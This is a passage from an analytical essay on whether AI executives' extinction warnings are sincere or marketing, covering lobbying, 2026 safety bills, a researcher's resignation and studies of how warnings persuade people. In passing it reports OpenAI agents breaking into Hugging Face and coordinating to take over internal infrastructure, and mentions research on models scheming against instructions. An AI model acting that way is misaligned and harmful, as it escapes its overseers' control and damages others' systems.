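Private remarks are better evidence of sincerity because no customer hears them. In an email of 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's litigation against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Altman was seeking support from Musk, who was already alarmed about AI, so even this email was partly a pitch. Lovely also quotes an unnamed employee of one of the companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found "quite a genuine concern".

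As the companies grew, their leaders' tone softened. In November 2023 Altman said he did not expect extinction, and in a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. The following month Amodei published 14,000 words on how good the world could become with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". If the warnings had simply been successful marketing, the fast-growing companies would have had every reason to continue them. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which would mean the warnings had become bad for business, although he accepts that the leaders' views may have changed as AI developed.

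The stark warnings returned in 2026. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of "civilization-level damage". Anthropic raised $30 billion the next month. In September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. Those dates fit the marketing theory. But AI had also improved sharply, which Amodei gave as a reason for the September essay, so a frightened leader would have spoken up at the same time. The softer tone of 2023 and 2024 is more informative because the two theories predict different things for those years.

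### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people cannot reconcile the warnings with the companies' work on AI. They say that a person who thought a machine might kill everyone would not build it.

The leaders answer that someone less careful would build AI anyway. Amodei writes that refusing to build it deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety.

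This answer is coherent, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe if his rivals build superintelligence without him, and a 20% chance if his company takes part and shares its safety work. He should carry on, even though he thinks the odds are appalling. But if his company's products also make rivals hurry, so that the chance with him in the race is really 30%, he should leave. The right choice depends on whether his company is more careful than the others and on how much it speeds them up. He has an interest in judging both in his own favour, and every leader may believe that his own company is the careful one, though they cannot all be right.

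Krueger disputes the claim that the race cannot be stopped. He told the Canadian committee that governments could stop it by controlling access to the energy and the huge numbers of chips that AI needs. He also gave less flattering reasons for continuing the race, including "the desire to make tons of money" and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

Continuing to build AI is therefore weak evidence about whether company leaders believe their own warnings. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy once provided a more demanding test. As Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described it, the policy committed the company to stop building if AI's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Heidy Khlaaf, also of the AI Now Institute, said the company was shedding a "veneer of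 safety" that it had used to market itself. A sincere company might have done the same if it no longer believed that stopping alone would help, but the change shows that outsiders should not rely on a voluntary promise.

OpenAI paused some of its own model training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can pause alone for a short time after a serious enough incident. A long pause would be harder, because competitors would have time to overtake the company.

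### What they lobbied for

How a company responds to proposed laws is a fairer test of its leader's warnings than whether it stops on its own, because a law would also bind less careful rivals. A leader who continues only because of competition should welcome such a law.

In May 2023 Altman seemed to welcome regulation when he proposed to a US Senate committee that the government license the most capable AI systems. But according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, his company, OpenAI, lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act and lobbied against SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI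 competitor, but the positions he lists are public.

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Musk supported the bill. The companies' warnings thus do not predict their lobbying very well. OpenAI took the same side as Meta, even though OpenAI's chief executive had called for licences and Meta's had called the fear hysterical.

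This record weakens the sincere-fear explanation more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of regulatory capture, in which a big company welcomes heavy rules. But SB 1047 targeted the largest models and would have burdened the leading companies themselves, so opposing it while supporting a liability shield fits a broader version, in which a company wants only the rules that suit it.

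In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies used fear to avoid almost all regulation. Cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about future harms to draw attention away from present ones. In March 2023 some of them called for a moratorium that none observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the language of the 2023 extinction statement and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. He writes that she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

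The usual reply to Kayser-Bril, that the companies cannot have been using fear to win regulation because they fought binding rules, misses his point. A company that wanted voluntary rules would naturally fight binding ones. His account does have two weaknesses. He shows that von der Leyen adopted the companies' language before she softened the law, but not that one caused the other. Extinction talk also led to SB 1047, a binding bill about catastrophic risk that the companies then had to work to defeat, so if they planned such talk as a way to avoid regulation, it worked badly in California.

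### The proposals of 2026

The companies went further in 2026. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

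Signing the letter required little sacrifice. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not ask any company to slow down yet. A policy expert who had spoken to many signatories told her "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later.

Amodei went further in his September essay, arguing that the slowdown should begin. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown at that point could protect Anthropic's lead. But Altman and Musk, who were behind, responded favourably, which they would hardly have done if they thought the plan served only Anthropic.

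A month later, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The word "imminent" fits a cyberattack much better than the danger Amodei usually describes, in which people gradually lose the ability to control a system.

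Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also found that the bill would let the outside evaluators who check models certify themselves. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would be required to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available. The bill would also override state laws on the most advanced AI. Hashim praised the bill's provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape containment, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

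Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a post that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to have become legal text (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised to revise the part on state laws. It also had a reason to fear arbitrary enforcement, because the Trump administration had forced it to suspend two models for several weeks that summer. That explains the draft, but the draft is still inadequate to the danger Amodei's essay describes.

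### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post drew more than 110 million views.

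Coxon could offer some evidence that he was sincere. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of the same recklessness. His warning is therefore much closer to a statement against interest than anything a chief executive has said. His accusation was also narrower than the headlines suggested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually "have to cut corners".

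The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him publicly: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

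Many people read this as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The timing is consistent with marketing, and Hubinger, unlike Coxon, still worked for the company. But his words don't fit that explanation, because a company that sells safety would want to tell people that AI is dangerous and that it knows what to do, and Hubinger said the company did not know. His number was not new either. Fortune (2026) compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 10% chance of humanity losing control of advanced AI with results as bad as extinction.

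In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) saw "not hypocrisy but a trap", because everyone involved seemed to believe in the danger and nobody thought they could stop alone. The two men agreed about the danger but not about whether that reasoning justified staying. Their exchange is good evidence that people inside the companies mean what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since both men had worked among colleagues who shared their fears.

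### Rivals accuse Anthropic of selling fear

Some people who call the warnings marketing run AI companies themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades, and gave it only to selected organisations. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people about a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). The same month OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by a small elite. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called her description a caricature.

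Altman presumably knows what sells AI, so his remark is some evidence that a warning can attract buyers. He was also disparaging a competitor that was taking OpenAI's business customers. The break-in at Hugging Face three months later showed that the fear was at least partly justified. A warning about hacking can be checked within months, unlike a warning about extinction.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

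On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build ...". They also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

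Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the Center added that Anthropic was pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it. The company's share prospectus also contained a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The signatories hold very different views on AI. They include Nate Soares and the leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI, who think superintelligence could kill everyone, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI hype. They could all sign because the charge is inconsistency, and even someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can object to a company that warns of it and then races towards it. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that the danger is real.

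The campaigners who signed the statement quote Amodei's warnings as the words of a man with every reason to keep quiet, but they have now endorsed the claim that his company's reputation for caution helps it raise money. If that is true, his warnings harm his interests less than the campaigners' argument assumes. They can still consistently quote him to show that he knows of the danger, or hold him to his own standard, which requires no assumption about his motives.

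In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson gave the company's usual answer that Anthropic wants to show AI can be built carefully and succeed commercially, and to make others compete on safety. Critics can test that answer against what Anthropic's rivals do. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The companies had begun to compete in admitting the problem while still racing to scale their models.

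## Whether quoting the leaders persuades people

Even a sincere and well-founded warning may not persuade people, so testing its effect means showing it to them and measuring how their views change. Few researchers have done this with the leaders' own words. The closest attempt is a pair of focus-group studies from the summer of 2026.

### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

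The first script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the writers replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", since people who might have dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now had a real case to think about.

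The comparison can't show whether incidents persuade people better than chief executives do, because the writers changed other things too. In the second script, they admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced an unpopular argument, that AI makes people dumber, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The news had also changed. In early August OpenAI disclosed that its agents had coordinated with one another and taken over internal infrastructure weeks before the break-in, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. Since most participants didn't know about the incident, the news probably helped mainly by giving the writers better material, though the coverage may also have made some people warier of AI in general. To separate these causes, Engagious would have had to test both scripts in the same week on people assigned to them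 at random.

The size of the effect is also impossible to check, because Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or any scores in its two-page summary. It doesn't name a sponsor either.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. This result may matter more to campaigners than the comparison, because it suggests they can win support for those laws without convincing anyone about extinction. They probably do need to convince people of that risk to win support for a ban on superintelligence, which is hard to justify to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

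### ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

Campaigners report better results with politicians. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, and later described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot.

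García Martínez advises opening a briefing with the 2023 extinction statement rather than the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the lawmaker will ask how and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. The adviser hands over the list of signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. (Hassabis has since moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it, so anyone reusing the script would need to update his title.) Some lawmakers are surprised, even uncomfortable, that the people building the technology signed. The adviser then asks what could be driving their concern and begins to explain how companies develop AI, an explanation the names are meant to make lawmakers willing to hear.

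Some lawmakers suspect that the chief executives are hyping AI to attract investment. García Martínez calls this "a fair concern" and recommends replying that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio give the same warning, as do current and former employees, some of whom were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak. Replying this way means conceding that the executives have something to gain and relying instead on people who have less to gain.

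One in three of the lawmakers later publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez gives these endorsements more weight than compliments, which is sensible because politicians are polite to visitors and a public endorsement exposes them to criticism.

Still, nobody knows how many would have signed without the quotations. The 45-minute briefings also drew on opinion polls, press articles, comparisons with bridges and medicines, and research in which AI models schemed against their instructions, any of which might have persuaded a lawmaker. The people who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't, and ControlAI had at first sought out parliamentarians with an interest in AI. Quoting the chief executives added almost nothing if 30% would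 have signed after a briefing that never mentioned them, but a great deal if only 5% would have. ControlAI could have tested this by leaving the executives out of a randomly chosen half of the briefings, although with about 35 lawmakers in each half, only a large difference would have shown up.

The later American figures don't establish whether quoting the leaders persuades people. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures only measure activity, and ControlAI gives no American equivalent of the British rate of one in three. The British rate would not apply in the US anyway, because there the group asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence, a much bigger request than targeted regulation.

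The surprise that helped in early 2025 may also have worn off. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (October 2026) quoted an Axios report that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products", safely. Axios blamed the founders' talk of global catastrophe for turning a complicated debate about regulation into a moral panic. These officials may still believe the warning, but hearing it again is unlikely to surprise them.

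### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Other researchers have tested which dangers move people, leaving aside who describes them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, alongside different alternatives, so the researchers could rank all 18 from the choices.

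Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them slightly higher, at fourth of six. Concrete statements of risk also worked better than appeals to consensus, the study's closest equivalent to citing a list of eminent signatories.

The method measures preference between messages, so a message can rank last of six and still persuade people. The study had no control group that saw no message, so it cannot show how far any message changed anyone's beliefs. It also compared subjects and styles of message, not speakers, so it is evidence against leading a mass campaign with extinction, whoever is quoted. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on everyday harms from AI. The survey was done before the Hugging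 Face break-in.

Extinction messages did better in older tests. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that wants the public to know about such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands (Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The items included a video of Musk entitled "I Tried To Warn You", a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, and a Salon article about why the world was entrusting AI to technology chief executives.

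The surveys used different speakers, but Musk's video also differed from the Salon article in length, medium and argument, so a difference in results would reveal little about Musk's influence. The surveys also had no control group. When people are asked the same question again after watching a frightening video, they can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it. The researchers did not check whether the change lasted.

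*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the same weakness. It covers 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are far from typical, as their initial estimate of 50% shows. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and time for questions, so a long argument can evidently persuade newcomers without a chief executive vouching for it.

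### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument by Hanna, Bender and other critics that existential risk narratives distract readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

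In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

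| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
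| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will give p-values below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

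Only one row supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The other estimates for immediate harm are all positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

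So a campaigner who quotes an extinction warning probably doesn't make readers care less about deepfakes or discrimination. The experiment doesn't show whether legislators, who have limited time, neglect one problem for the other. Reading a few headlines also had only a small effect, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, measured straight after reading. The experiment varied the message but not the speaker.

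### Why people reject the warning

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said that humans would keep control of AI (8.8%), that its benefits counted against the statement (8.8%), or that it was not capable of such harm (5%). An explanation could be counted under more than one reason.

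Rethink Priorities listed eight reasons people gave for disagreeing with the statement, and none was that the signatories were selling something. The question did not ask about the signatories, so some people may have had that suspicion without mentioning it. Still, the list suggests that a more impressive name would have won over few of these people. Someone who considers climate change a higher priority, for example, can believe Altman and still disagree. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was meant to convey seriousness, but it annoyed many respondents, one of whom wrote "It's not nuclear war bad".

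Citing an actual incident answers some of these objections directly. One respondent doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down text messages. The Hugging Face break-in is a much better reply to that person than a quotation from Amodei, which may be why Engagious's second script did better. But it doesn't answer the person who cares more about the climate. Younger people gave the "other priorities" reason more often than older people (43.3% to 27.8%), although Rethink Priorities found this while exploring the data and wants to confirm it with a larger sample.

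### Trust in the people quoted

Most Americans distrust the AI industry. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Ludwig (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Key finding* that few Americans have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. Amodei has called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

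Young adults are harsher still. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine named executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. Microsoft's Nadella was the most trusted, at only 35%.

Distrust of a leader can make quoting him more or less persuasive, depending on the conclusion the campaigner wants listeners to draw. A listener who distrusts Altman has a reason to dismiss the argument that AI must be dangerous because he says so. The same distrust helps the argument that a man who describes his product this way should not be left to regulate himself. The pollsters asked whether people trust the leaders to behave responsibly, not whether people believe them when they say AI is dangerous.

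The conservatives Engagious studied were unmoved by the executives' warnings, more likely because they were less worried about AI to begin with. Distrust of business doesn't explain the split either, since Republicans were the most trusting political group in Gallup's poll, at 35%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, against 28% of Republicans. In the earlier illustration, a warning raised a listener's belief in serious danger from 10% to about 18%. A listener who trusted the speaker equally but began at 2% would reach only about 4%, and might well tell a focus group that the warning was unconvincing.

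Campaigners could quote scientists instead, as ControlAI does when a lawmaker suspects hype, though scientists may not persuade everyone equally well either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that AI is not a polarised issue in the United States, but Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

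### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have kept a warning's wording the same and changed only the speaker. Engagious came closest, but it replaced the speakers with a story. Until somebody runs one, nobody can say whether a warning is more persuasive when attributed to Altman than when attributed to Hinton or to no one.

It would not be difficult to test whether the speaker's name changes how persuasive a warning is. Researchers would show randomly chosen groups the same sentence under different names, show another group nothing, and ask everyone about the danger and about particular laws, preferably again some weeks later. They would need a large sample, because changing the speaker probably has less effect than showing a warning at all. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, detecting a difference of an eighth of a point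 between two speakers, half the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found for headlines, takes roughly 1,000 people per group. Their third experiment was about that size.

The 2023 extinction statement would work well for testing whether a warning's persuasiveness depends on who endorses it. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio all signed the same sentence, so researchers could truthfully tell each group of participants that a different signatory had endorsed it.
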